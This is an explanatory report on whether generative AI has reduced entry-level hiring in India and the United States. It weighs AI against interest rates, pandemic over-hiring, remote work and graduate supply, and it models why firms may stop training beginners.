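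The method would give a misleading estimate if something else affected exposed occupations at about the same time, as happened in India. Technology companies had hired very heavily in 2021–22 and were starting to cut back when ChatGPT appeared. Software jobs are highly exposed, so β would include part of that cutback. The 20% figure is evidence that exposed work did worse, and is probably an upper estimate of AI's effect on listings by 2025.

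### The IIT Madras warning

The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading Indian engineering institute, published the white paper *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* in October 2026. The paper argues that people should study the tasks within a job before deciding whether AI will remove it. It says routine tasks are individually worth little but "collectively teach the judgement a worker later needs in a senior role" (webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026)). It sees the greatest risk in IT, outsourced office work, finance and professional services.

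The examples are resetting passwords, checking basic contracts and writing standard code. As a remedy, the researchers suggest having juniors supervise AI and correct its mistakes, according to *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese summary of The Hindu's report. The researchers leave open whether companies will redesign junior jobs this way or just hire fewer people.

The researchers are right to leave this question open, since their paper offers a framework and does not measure hiring. They acknowledge that they had little Indian data, especially on changes in job quality. They also point to new work for people who take over cases that AI can't handle, but nobody systematically tracks whether these are steady jobs or piecework.

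Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* (2026) reports that AI does more than a third of entry-level tasks in India, according to a survey of human resources leaders by Cognizant, a large employer of Indian engineers, and Pearson, an education company. Both companies could gain business from employers who believe this. The finding also doesn't mean that a third of entry-level jobs will disappear, because workers can spend the time saved on other work, as most of the Danish chatbot users did.

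### Did AI remove a fifth of entry-level roles?

The boldest estimate comes from *Is India ready for Agentic AI?*, a report by the consulting firm EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. The report is the source of the claim that technology services firms have already cut 20–25% of entry-level roles by using automation and AI. Kaul also cites its example of a large IT company that reduced entry-level recruitment by nearly 30% and raised mid-career hiring by 20%. Consultants call the resulting workforce a diamond because it is narrow at the bottom and wide in the middle.

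For the same report, EY surveyed more than 200 leaders of Indian enterprises in 2025 and found that 47% of organisations had several generative AI uses in operation (EY's *Agentic AI report 2026*). If the 20–25% rests on answers like these, it reflects executives' estimates, not a count of posts. EY also advises companies on adopting AI. In addition, "automation" includes software unrelated to generative AI. The figure is useful as a sign of what Indian executives believe, but weak as a measurement.

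A 20–25% cut in entry-level roles can reduce hiring by much more than 20–25%, though people often read the two as the same. A role is a post that someone fills for several years. Suppose a company has 90,000 entry-level posts and a third of them fall vacant each year through promotions and departures, so it hires 30,000 new graduates a year. If it cuts posts by 20% in one year by leaving vacancies unfilled, it hires only 12,000 that year, a fall of 60%. If it cuts posts by 25%, it hires 7,500, a fall of 75%.

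So a cut of 20–25% in roles could produce a fall in hiring as large as the one since 2021–22, but only briefly. Once a 20% cut is complete, the company has 72,000 posts and needs 24,000 freshers a year. If AI had removed a fifth of the roles only once, fresher hiring should by now be recovering to about four fifths of its normal level. The 2026 vacancy figures don't show that recovery, so either employers are still removing roles or other things are holding down recruitment.

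### The boom, the clients and the multinationals

The most important of those other factors is the hiring boom of 2021–22, during the pandemic. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the later cuts in entry-level IT jobs to over-hiring as well as automation. The 380,000 figure therefore does not represent a normal year. If a normal intake were 200,000, to take an illustrative number, 180,000 of the 260,000 missing jobs would reflect the end of the boom and 80,000 would be a real decline. The Week also reports that fewer employees are now leaving, so companies have fewer places to fill.

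Over-hiring becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. Someone hired in early 2022 had more than four years' experience by the summer of 2026. An old surplus of juniors therefore can't easily explain why vacancies for people with up to two years' experience fell 44% in the latest year, while technology vacancies as a whole fell 17%.

Weak demand from clients is another possible explanation. Kay's article describes companies abroad buying less amid economic and geopolitical uncertainty, and the biggest Indian IT firms now employ 5–6% fewer people than in 2023. Experienced staff are also losing jobs, including a 45-year-old engineer in Bengaluru whom Oracle, the American software company, dismissed in March. A union claims that Oracle dismissed about 10,000 other employees in India at the same time. A general slump in orders would explain both layoffs like these and fewer jobs for new graduates.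 But American clients are also adopting AI quickly, and to a firm in Bengaluru, an order that shrinks because AI does part of the work looks the same as one that shrinks because demand is weak.

Business process outsourcing, the part of the industry that runs call centres and back offices for other companies, helps to separate the effects of AI from those of falling demand. Slides from the World Bank (2026) describe rapid adoption of AI in the sector alongside a surge in exports and job losses among younger workers with fairly high skills. Because exports grew, falling demand can't explain the job losses. This is the best evidence from India that young people have lost work because of AI, although it concerns outsourced office work more than software engineering.

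Some work has also moved to Indian offices run by multinationals, known as global capability centres. If an American bank moves a 500-person project from an Indian supplier to its own office in Hyderabad, the supplier needs fewer freshers but India has lost no jobs. Fewer freshers are hired overall only if the bank's office recruits fewer than the supplier did, which it might well do, since it can hire engineers the suppliers have already trained. The fall from 380,000 to 120,000 covers the whole technology sector, which should include these offices, so a simple transfer of hiring from suppliers to multinationals can't explain it.

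The most likely explanation is that the end of the boom caused most of the early fall in hiring, and that AI use by both clients and the Indian companies is part of why hiring has stayed low and got worse in 2026.

### What graduates stand to lose

The problem looks small in national figures. In October, a World Bank Group executive director said that slightly over 4% of Indian jobs were at risk of disruption from AI, compared with a mid-teens percentage in most developed economies (Times of Oman, *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, 2026). Pokharna notes that between 8 and 10 million Indians join the workforce each year, so technology companies gave a first job to fewer than one in twenty of them even in the boom year, and to about one in seventy or eighty by 2024–25.

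The loss falls on graduates, who were already struggling to find suitable work. Their unemployment rate is 11.2%, against 3.1% for the whole workforce, and more than 45% of those with jobs are overqualified for them. Some unemployed graduates are probably waiting for a good job while their families support them, which poorer workers can't afford to do. But those jobs are often in IT. Pokharna adds that starting pay in the industry has stagnated for more than a decade. Kaul says this is because colleges produced so many engineers, many of them poorly trained, that companies could hire even the slightly better ones very cheaply.

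An engineering degree from an ordinary college was worth the fees largely because an employer would complete the graduate's training. ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, finds that the extra pay Indians get for education is falling and concludes that more credentials won't be enough. Graduates who don't find IT jobs could look for work in manufacturing, logistics, health care and renewable energy, where, according to The Week, jobs are growing. Pokharna wants the government to extend its National Apprenticeship Promotion Scheme to office work and to offer tax credits or wage subsidies to firms that hire new graduates. Indian taxpayers would then pay for training that foreign clients used to fund through their bills.

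## Whether AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring

Payroll records show that large American employers hired fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs, but not why. It is hard to test whether AI is a cause because, as Brookings warned, exposed jobs have a lot else in common. Anything else that reduced hiring in those jobs after 2022 would leave much the same pattern in the data.

The fall in entry-level hiring began in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI probably did not start it. AI has probably deepened the fall since then, most clearly in junior programming jobs. Nobody knows how much of the national fall AI caused. The best estimates, for technical jobs at large firms, range from a tenth to a half.

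### Higher interest rates

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms put off expanding and hire fewer people. If rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring, it should have started falling that spring, mostly in industries sensitive to borrowing costs, and steadied once rates stopped rising.

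Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the downturn came when this explanation predicts. They analysed 238 million American job advertisements and found that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. Employers across the country are unlikely to have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but other researchers' data show the same early downturn.

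They also point out that a general hiring freeze would look like one aimed at young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired nobody and laid nobody off for a year, its 22–25 group would shrink by 25%. The older groups would stay the same size because younger workers would age into them.

This arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that to interest rates. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to rates, and those sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

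The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses data from a 2020 study of monetary policy that Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited to support their own case. In those data, the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Young people in exposed jobs also did worse than average whether or not their occupation was sensitive to rates. However, the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so they may understate the effect of rates on banks and software firms in 2022.

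When the Stanford economists controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier declines were at least partly due to other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, since employers had had time to adopt it by 2024. But the 2024 date comes from the firm-controlled estimates, which weakened in the August revision.

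Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give interest rates more weight. They used benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk rose in exposed groups from early 2022 and mostly levelled off after ChatGPT's release. In a regression without interest rates, exposed workers seem to have fared much worse after the release. That effect disappears when the regression allows rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others.

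This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. The country has only one interest rate path, and rates stayed high while AI was spreading, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Benefit claims also miss most people looking for a first job.

The strongest evidence against interest rates as the main cause came later, as rates stabilised and then fell. The gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI kept widening into the middle of 2026, and employers' demand for juniors and seniors diverged. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for both had fallen roughly in parallel up to August 2025. By May 2026, entry-level advertisements were down 7.5% on the year and senior ones were up 14.7%, according to data from the jobs website Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Higher borrowing costs would not obviously lead employers to seek more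 senior staff and fewer juniors.

### Over-hiring during the pandemic

If firms were only correcting for excess hiring in 2021, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI should have fallen back to its earlier level relative to other jobs and stopped there.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by about November 2022, reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

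The 2020 peak was probably due in large part to hotels and similar employers cutting staff during lockdowns, so it is a poor measure of how far office employers over-hired. Even so, a staff surplus from 2021 should not still be holding down recruitment in 2026, so over-hiring is a good explanation for 2022 and 2023 but a weak one for the years since.

Frank and colleagues hypothesize that a change in American tax law made the correction worse. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years instead of taking it at once, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The tax rule can't explain most of the Stanford result, which hardly changes when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

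Frank and colleagues also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to look for early trouble among graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. This shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released and did not change sharply at its release. The same graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market had worsened for graduates generally. These data end in December 2024, so they don't cover the later widening.

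### Remote work and offshoring

Beginners may be harder to train and supervise remotely, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer experienced hires. Many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the ADP payroll records. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and identified juniors by role rather than age. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026)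 cites a German study whose result is closer to Lambert and Schindler's. In that study, the link between exposure and young people's employment was not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession.

Remote work could also help companies replace juniors with AI, because work already done online is easier to hand to software. If so, the remote-work and AI explanations partly overlap.

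Offshoring is the less convincing part of this explanation. If American firms had moved many junior programming jobs to India, Indian companies should have been hiring more graduates, but their graduate hiring fell by about two thirds. The jobs might have gone to experienced Indian engineers instead, though there is little direct evidence of this. Such a shift would still leave fewer entry-level jobs in the United States.

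### More graduates chasing graduate jobs

If more people graduate and the number of graduate jobs stays the same, a smaller share of graduates will get one. Jones and Law (2026), in *The entry-level job market is the worst it's been in 37 years*, say that a record number of new workers are arriving just as employers cut back. People entering the workforce made up 13.3% of unemployed Americans in July 2025, the highest share in 37 years. That share may be high partly because layoffs were low, which left fewer experienced people among the unemployed.

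A larger supply of graduates can explain longer job searches and higher unemployment, but it should not reduce the number of young people in graduate jobs. If anything, it should increase that number by lowering starting pay. But young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell, and their starting pay showed no clear link with exposure, so demand must have fallen too. Jones and Law's own figures are consistent with this, since finance and information firms have cut an average of 9,000 jobs a month since 2023, after adding 44,000 a month before the pandemic.

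Competition from older applicants fits the data better. In May 2026, people with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs, according to *The Capability Transfer*, which again cites Indeed. When employers hire them instead of beginners, young people's employment would fall even if employers wanted just as many workers. But this doesn't explain why experienced people started applying for these jobs. The reason could be the same general weakness in hiring.

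### A market with little hiring and little firing

In September 2025 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, described the American economy as a "low-firing, low-hiring environment". The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) explains that firms in such an economy keep their staff but hire few new people. This does a great deal of harm to people without jobs but little to those who have one.

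In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that the business cycle explains young people's difficulties finding work. Job openings have fallen since April 2023, but layoffs have stayed low. From April 2023 to December 2025, the share of 18–24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share among 25–64-year-olds rose slightly.

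The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) estimates how much each of five factors affected young workers' employment. It estimates that fewer job openings reduced the share of recent graduates in work by 2.6 percentage points, and that demand for AI skills reduced it by 0.8. It concludes that the business cycle matters most and that AI makes things somewhat worse.

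In this comparison, "AI" means job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which is very different from employers using AI to do juniors' work. If AI leads a firm to advertise fewer junior posts, the estimate counts the loss under job openings rather than AI. The model also fits the data for graduates badly. Its five factors together predict a fall of about 1.1 points, when the actual fall was 3.2, and it oddly attributes a gain of 2.2 points to the decline of manufacturing.

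The low-hire explanation is convincing for young people as a whole, but it explains the difference between occupations less well. Newcomers to jobs less exposed to AI depend on openings just as much, yet young people's employment in those jobs grew by about 10%.

### What the Stanford controls show

The August 2026 version of the Stanford study tests several of these explanations together by adding controls to its comparison of the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Each control, in effect, limits the comparison to occupations that are similar in some other respect. The table shows the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25. It gives separate figures for firms with continuous records since 2018 and for the larger group with records since 2021.

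| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Of the three controls, only education changes the gap much. With all three included, the gap is no longer statistically significant in either group of firms. For firms with records since 2018, the margin of error runs from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so the data are consistent with both no gap and the full original gap.

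Jobs that need a degree may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a slump in office work or the damage that school and university closures did to recent graduates' skills. If so, jobs exposed to AI declined because graduates do them, and the smaller estimate is the better one.

Education may also be part of how AI affects hiring. Generative AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach formally, and a degree certifies this kind of knowledge. If AI therefore reduces demand for graduates, controlling for education would remove part of AI's own effect.

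Under both accounts, the gap should shrink when the economists control for education, so the shrinkage doesn't show which is right. The ideal comparison would be between exposed and unexposed jobs that both need a degree, but hardly any unexposed jobs need one. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

The economists also found that employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation. But where more than 70% have degrees, employment declined generally and exposure made less difference. The economists also tried to measure codified knowledge directly and found slower employment growth for beginners in occupations that rely on it. However, their measure is based partly on how much education a job requires, and the result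 is not significant after controlling for the share of graduates.

They give four reasons to take AI seriously despite these doubts. The first two, the continued widening after interest rates peaked and the fall below the pre-pandemic level, count against temporary causes but not against lasting ones such as remote work. The third and best reason is that the decline follows the use of AI for automation and is steepest for the youngest, a pattern that doesn't obviously follow from any of the rival explanations. The last is that Tucker found a similar pattern in government records, which helps to show that the decline is real but reveals little about its cause.

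The economists themselves call their results "early, descriptive indicators", not causal estimates.

### Cuts made before AI can do the work

AI can reduce hiring before it is able to do a junior's job, but the argument from timing is based on the assumption that it can't. An employer recruiting in 2023 is partly deciding how many staff it will need in 2025. If it expects AI to do the work by then, it may hire fewer juniors in 2023.

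Such expectations could explain a quick reaction to ChatGPT, but not easily a downturn that began in spring 2022, when few employers had reason to expect such a tool. Appealing to them also makes the AI explanation harder to disprove, since one can attribute almost any later fall in hiring to what managers expected.

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (2026). *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% had made low to moderate cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones and another 29% were hiring fewer people. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* says 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring. That figure probably adds the two groups that cut headcount to the one that hired fewer people, in which case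 it overstates how many had limited recruitment.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the low level of American layoffs. The New York Fed's surveys of businesses in its region produce much smaller figures. In August 2026, about 15% of service firms said they had hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, up from 12% a year earlier, and 4% said they had laid people off because of it, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the bank's blog. The question is well worded because firms have to compare what they did with what they would have done without AI. But it covers only the effects of using AI, so it could miss a firm that stopped recruiting because of what it expected AI to do later. It also covers workers of all ages.

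Employers' plans are a poor guide to what they do. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms that used AI expected it to lead to layoffs within six months. A similar share had expected this a year earlier, but only 1% reported any such layoffs, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*.

In the summer of 2026, managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy answered a survey in which Rost and Stephany asked how the availability of AI would affect their hiring of entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but more expected a decrease for entry-level staff than for experienced staff. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected a decrease, 5.5% an increase and 63% no effect. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. The sample includes only about one in eight of the firms contacted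 and has too many large firms to represent German business.

In an experiment within the same survey, some managers imagined a lasting need for more staff to do standardised work such as data maintenance, while others imagined a lasting need for entry-level work that takes judgement. On a five-point scale, the second group was about half a point less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This suggests that managers see AI more as a substitute for routine work than for junior staff in general. However, the experiment measured what managers said about an imaginary vacancy, not whom they hired.

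One experiment is evidence against the idea that expectations alone reduce hiring. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, told a random selection of German tax advisers how much of their work software could automate. The advisers had underestimated this and revised their views. They expected higher productivity and better financial results, but did not change their short-term hiring plans. The experiment covered only one profession, and big technology firms whose investors are watching may react differently.

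Some employers have clearly cut hiring because they expect AI to raise productivity. John Graham, who worked on a survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives describe are more hoped for than realised. But executives' stated reasons for cutting hiring are weak evidence, for the same reason they are in layoff announcements, and no survey shows how many entry-level jobs these cuts removed.

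### A design that can separate the causes

The ideal test would be to give AI to some firms at random and withhold it from others, so that interest rates and past over-hiring affected both groups equally. Few companies would agree to this. The next best option is to study a chance event that made some firms adopt AI earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a natural experiment in the way companies buy software. They studied 5,414 multinationals that already stored their code on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon. In January 2023, GitHub launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for companies. Large firms need approval for a new tool from lawyers, security staff and buyers, who already meet when the firm's GitHub contract comes up for review. The review dates were set before the launch,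 so some firms had a convenient time to buy Copilot months before others.

A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Reviewed firms were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers, with no significant change in departures. If the reviews affected hiring only by leading about one firm in five to adopt Copilot, those firms must have cut technical hiring by roughly a third. The economists' quarterly estimate is a 29% fall, but the margin of error runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

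Several checks count against other explanations for the fall in hiring. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so the reviews don't just coincide with annual budget cuts. A general hiring freeze would have reduced hiring of accountants at the same firms, but it did not fall. The reduction came mainly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no clear fall for experienced ones. The firms did not shift hiring to India, although that estimate is imprecise.

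This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced entry-level hiring, but it also shows that other causes mattered at least as much. Average technical hiring at these firms fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Copilot accounts for 10% of the fall if one counts only the average effect of reaching a review, and 19% if one counts the firms that adopted because of the review. The share reaches 51% only if every adopter reacted as strongly as those firms did. The monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

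The study also suggests why simpler comparisons of adopters with other firms give conflicting results. Firms that later bought Copilot had grown unusually fast in 2021. Comparing them with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release makes AI seem to reduce hiring by 10% but increase technical employment by almost 7%. Both figures partly reflect that earlier growth.

Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether firms hired fewer juniors because Copilot saved work or because managers expected it to. Like the Danish study, theirs would not detect a cut in hiring that every firm made at once in anticipation of AI. To separate these two explanations, researchers could randomly give employers evidence of what AI can do, as Brüll and colleagues did, and then track those employers' actual hiring in payroll records for several years.

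Their data also stop in June 2025 and cover a tool that mostly suggested code and answered questions. Companies still buy AI through contracts with fixed review dates, so researchers could use the same method to study newer systems that carry out whole programming tasks. A new study would also need records of who was starting a first job and whether the beginners these firms turned away found work elsewhere.

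## Why a firm may stop training beginners

A company that hires a beginner gets some routine work straight away and perhaps a skilled employee in a few years. AI reduces the value of the routine work. The company may then stop hiring beginners even when training them would be worth more than it costs, because part of the benefit goes to the workers and their later employers.

A fall in hiring does not show that this has happened. Firms that bought GitHub Copilot because of a contract review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, but they may have needed fewer people to write code. Economists use models of training to judge when such a decision is sensible and when it leaves people worse off overall. The models explain well how firms could end up training too few people, but they are of little use for estimating how often this happens.

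### What a beginner pays with

Few beginners can pay cash for training, so they exchange work for it. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Martinez, 2026), Luis Rayo, who teaches strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, explains that employers train beginners and, for a while, pay them less than their work is worth. Rayo worries that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing" because AI now does the menial work almost for free.

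Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a big law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers her salary and leaves plenty for the partners. AI tools can now do document reviews in minutes that used to take weeks, so clients are unlikely to keep paying for weeks of work.

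Other employers lose money on beginners at first and earn it back later. Indian software companies, for example, lose money on a fresher in the months before the fresher joins a client's project. A smaller fall in the value of junior work could make training beginners unprofitable for these employers.

CEPS's *Stop ‘techwashing’ layoffs* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that managers choose to cut junior posts and are not forced to by technology. That is true, but a manager who keeps training people when competitors stop will pay the full cost and may then lose the trained staff to those competitors. The industry can therefore end up short of skilled people even if each firm makes a sensible choice.

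### Codified and tacit knowledge

Junior investment bankers spend much of their time filling in financial models and checking documents. These tasks have standard procedures, so the knowledge they require is mostly codified. A good banker also has to choose the right model and notice when a figure looks wrong even though it has passed every check. Nobody has fully written down how to do that. Ide (2025) uses this example in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* to show what such tacit knowledge adds.

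Generative AI was trained largely on text, so it is strongest at work where people have written a lot down. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) contrasts such work with that of a factory's head of engineering, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, then has to persuade both the workers and the bosses to accept the plan. Much of what she needs to know is specific to that factory. An AI model could do most of her separate tasks well and still be unable to do her job.

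AI can also make tacit knowledge more valuable. When drafts and analyses take almost no effort to produce, someone who can tell the good ones from the bad can use many more of them. Garicano calls the skill level needed to direct AI and check its work the "supervision threshold". People below it compete with AI. The threshold rises as AI improves, so beginners must learn more before they are useful.

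Beginners mostly acquire tacit knowledge by working beside people who have it. Ide cites a 2026 study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, which makes employers reluctant to pay for training.

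The line between the two kinds of knowledge is less firm than this suggests. In *AI and the Future of Talent*, slides published by the Bank of Spain, Garicano (2025) states without qualification that AI can replace the use of tacit knowledge. AI models learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down first. Garicano describes a large software company where an AI assistant passed the best customer support agents' habits on to new agents.

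This is compatible with the factory example, because support agents leave thousands of recorded conversations from which a model can learn what a good answer looks like, whereas hardly anyone records how a head of engineering wins over a sceptical foreman. Tacit knowledge is therefore safest from automation where it leaves few records, and employers who want to automate a job have good reason to start keeping records.

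### Who pays when trained workers can leave

In *Human Capital* (1964), the American economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of who pays for training. He distinguished training that is useful at only one employer, such as learning its in-house software, from general training, such as learning to program, which is useful at many. If employers compete freely for people with general skills, a trained worker's pay rises by as much as her output. The firm that trained her has to match that pay or lose her, so it earns no return on the training. Firms therefore won't pay for general training, and workers pay for it by accepting low wages while they learn.

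Garicano, like many others, describes this as a poaching problem that leads to too little training. But Becker's theory implies that training falls short when beginners can neither live on low wages for a while nor borrow, because otherwise they would buy all the training that is worth its cost.

In practice many firms do pay for general training, and German companies do so on a large scale through apprenticeships. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why in several papers in the late 1990s. Training usually raises a worker's output by more than it raises her pay, and the firm keeps the difference for as long as she stays. Her pay rises less because changing jobs takes time and effort, and because other employers can't easily tell how good she is, so they don't offer her full value. Minimum wages and union agreements can have the same effect by holding up untrained workers' pay.

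These theories are compatible. In both, someone pays for training out of what the beginner produces now or what the trained worker will produce later, and AI can change both amounts.

### How AI can change the firm's decision

Suppose a beginner costs a firm 60 in pay and supervisors' time, and her work is worth 45, so the firm loses 15 while it trains her. The training will later raise her output by 40, wherever she works. Her pay will go up by 20, and whoever employs her will keep the other 20. She has an 80% chance of staying, so the firm expects to gain 16 (0.8 × 20). That is slightly more than the 15 it loses, so it hires her.

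Then AI becomes able to do part of her work cheaply, and the value of what she produces falls to 30. Nothing else changes.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the beginner | 60 | 60 |
| Value of her work | 45 | 30 |
| Loss during training | 15 | 30 |
| Firm's expected later gain | 16 | 16 |
| Firm's overall result | +1 | −14 |
| Expected gain for her and other employers | 24 | 24 |
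| Result for everyone together | +25 | +10 |

The firm now does better by not hiring her. But the training would still have been worth 40 and cost only 30, so everyone together gives up a net gain of 10. This assumes that the 60 fairly measures what her time and her supervisors' time would be worth elsewhere.

The firm stops hiring when the beginner's work is worth less than 44. If her work is worth between 20 and 44, the firm turns her away even though training her would be worthwhile overall. Below 20, the firm is right to turn her away because the skill would cost more than it is worth, so even in this simple example some first jobs should disappear. No one knows how many of the jobs that have already gone were worth keeping.

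The firm's decision also depends on what it expects AI to do later. Suppose AI does none of the beginner's work yet, but managers think it will do some of the skilled work by the time she finishes training. If they lower their estimate of the later gain from 20 to 18, the firm expects only 14.4, which is less than the 15 it would lose. It then makes an anticipatory hiring cut because of a small change in a forecast. Firms that made a large profit on each trainee would react less strongly.

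AI can also give the firm a reason to hire beginners. If AI made trained workers so productive that the firm expected to gain at least 37.5 from each one who stayed, it would hire the beginner even though her work was worth only 30.

In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter tested how employers react to such forecasts. They presented different automation forecasts to recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations, and asked about their plans for training positions. The recruiters planned larger cuts when AI was expected to take over more of the work or to do so sooner. This is fairly good evidence that employers think about training positions roughly as in the example. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and earlier surveys found that employers' plans about AI poorly predict what they do.

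### Garicano and Rayo's apprenticeship model

The example treats training as one step, but a senior lawyer can decide how quickly to teach a junior one. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models that choice. In the model, the apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. She can also leave at any time with what she has learned. The senior therefore has a reason to teach slowly and keep her working.

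In the model, AI does basic work almost for free, so an apprentice who knows less than AI has nothing to offer. AI also makes highly trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare these two effects using the "expertise leverage ratio", which Garicano's conference slides define as what an AI-assisted expert produces divided by what AI produces alone.

Their main result is that an apprenticeship is guaranteed to remain at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI if this ratio is above e (about 2.718). If a trained person with AI produces 90 and AI alone produces 30, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI alone produces 40, the ratio is 2.25 and the guarantee no longer applies.

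A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose the apprentice works unpaid until she is fully trained, when she will produce 90 a year. Both she and the senior discount future income at 10% a year. If the senior teaches her too much too early, she will leave and start earning. She stays only if her final income is worth the wait, so the longer she still has to go, the less the senior can afford to have taught her. Her work is then worth, in today's money:

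senior's return = T × V × e^(−rT)

T is the length of training in years, V is the output of a trained person, and r is the discount rate. Longer training brings more years of unpaid work, but the apprentice starts at a lower level. The return is highest when T = 1/r, which is ten years in this case. The apprentice then starts at V/e, or about 33.

If AI alone produces 30, this plan still works, because an apprentice who starts at 33 is ahead of AI from her first day. If AI alone produces 40, her work is worth nothing to the senior until he has brought her up to 40, and he can't charge her for that knowledge. This shortens the period in which she works in exchange for the rest of what he teaches her.

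| AI alone produces | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 | 10 years | 331 |
| 40 | 2.25 | 8.1 years | 324 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | 243 |
| 80 | 1.1 | 1.2 years | 94 |

A ratio above e is enough to keep training as profitable as it was before AI, but training can stay profitable, and apprenticeships can survive, at a lower ratio. At 2.25, the senior's return is only 2% lower than at 3, and it may even be higher than before AI. For example, if a trained person produced 80 without AI and produces 90 with it, the return rises from about 294 to 324.

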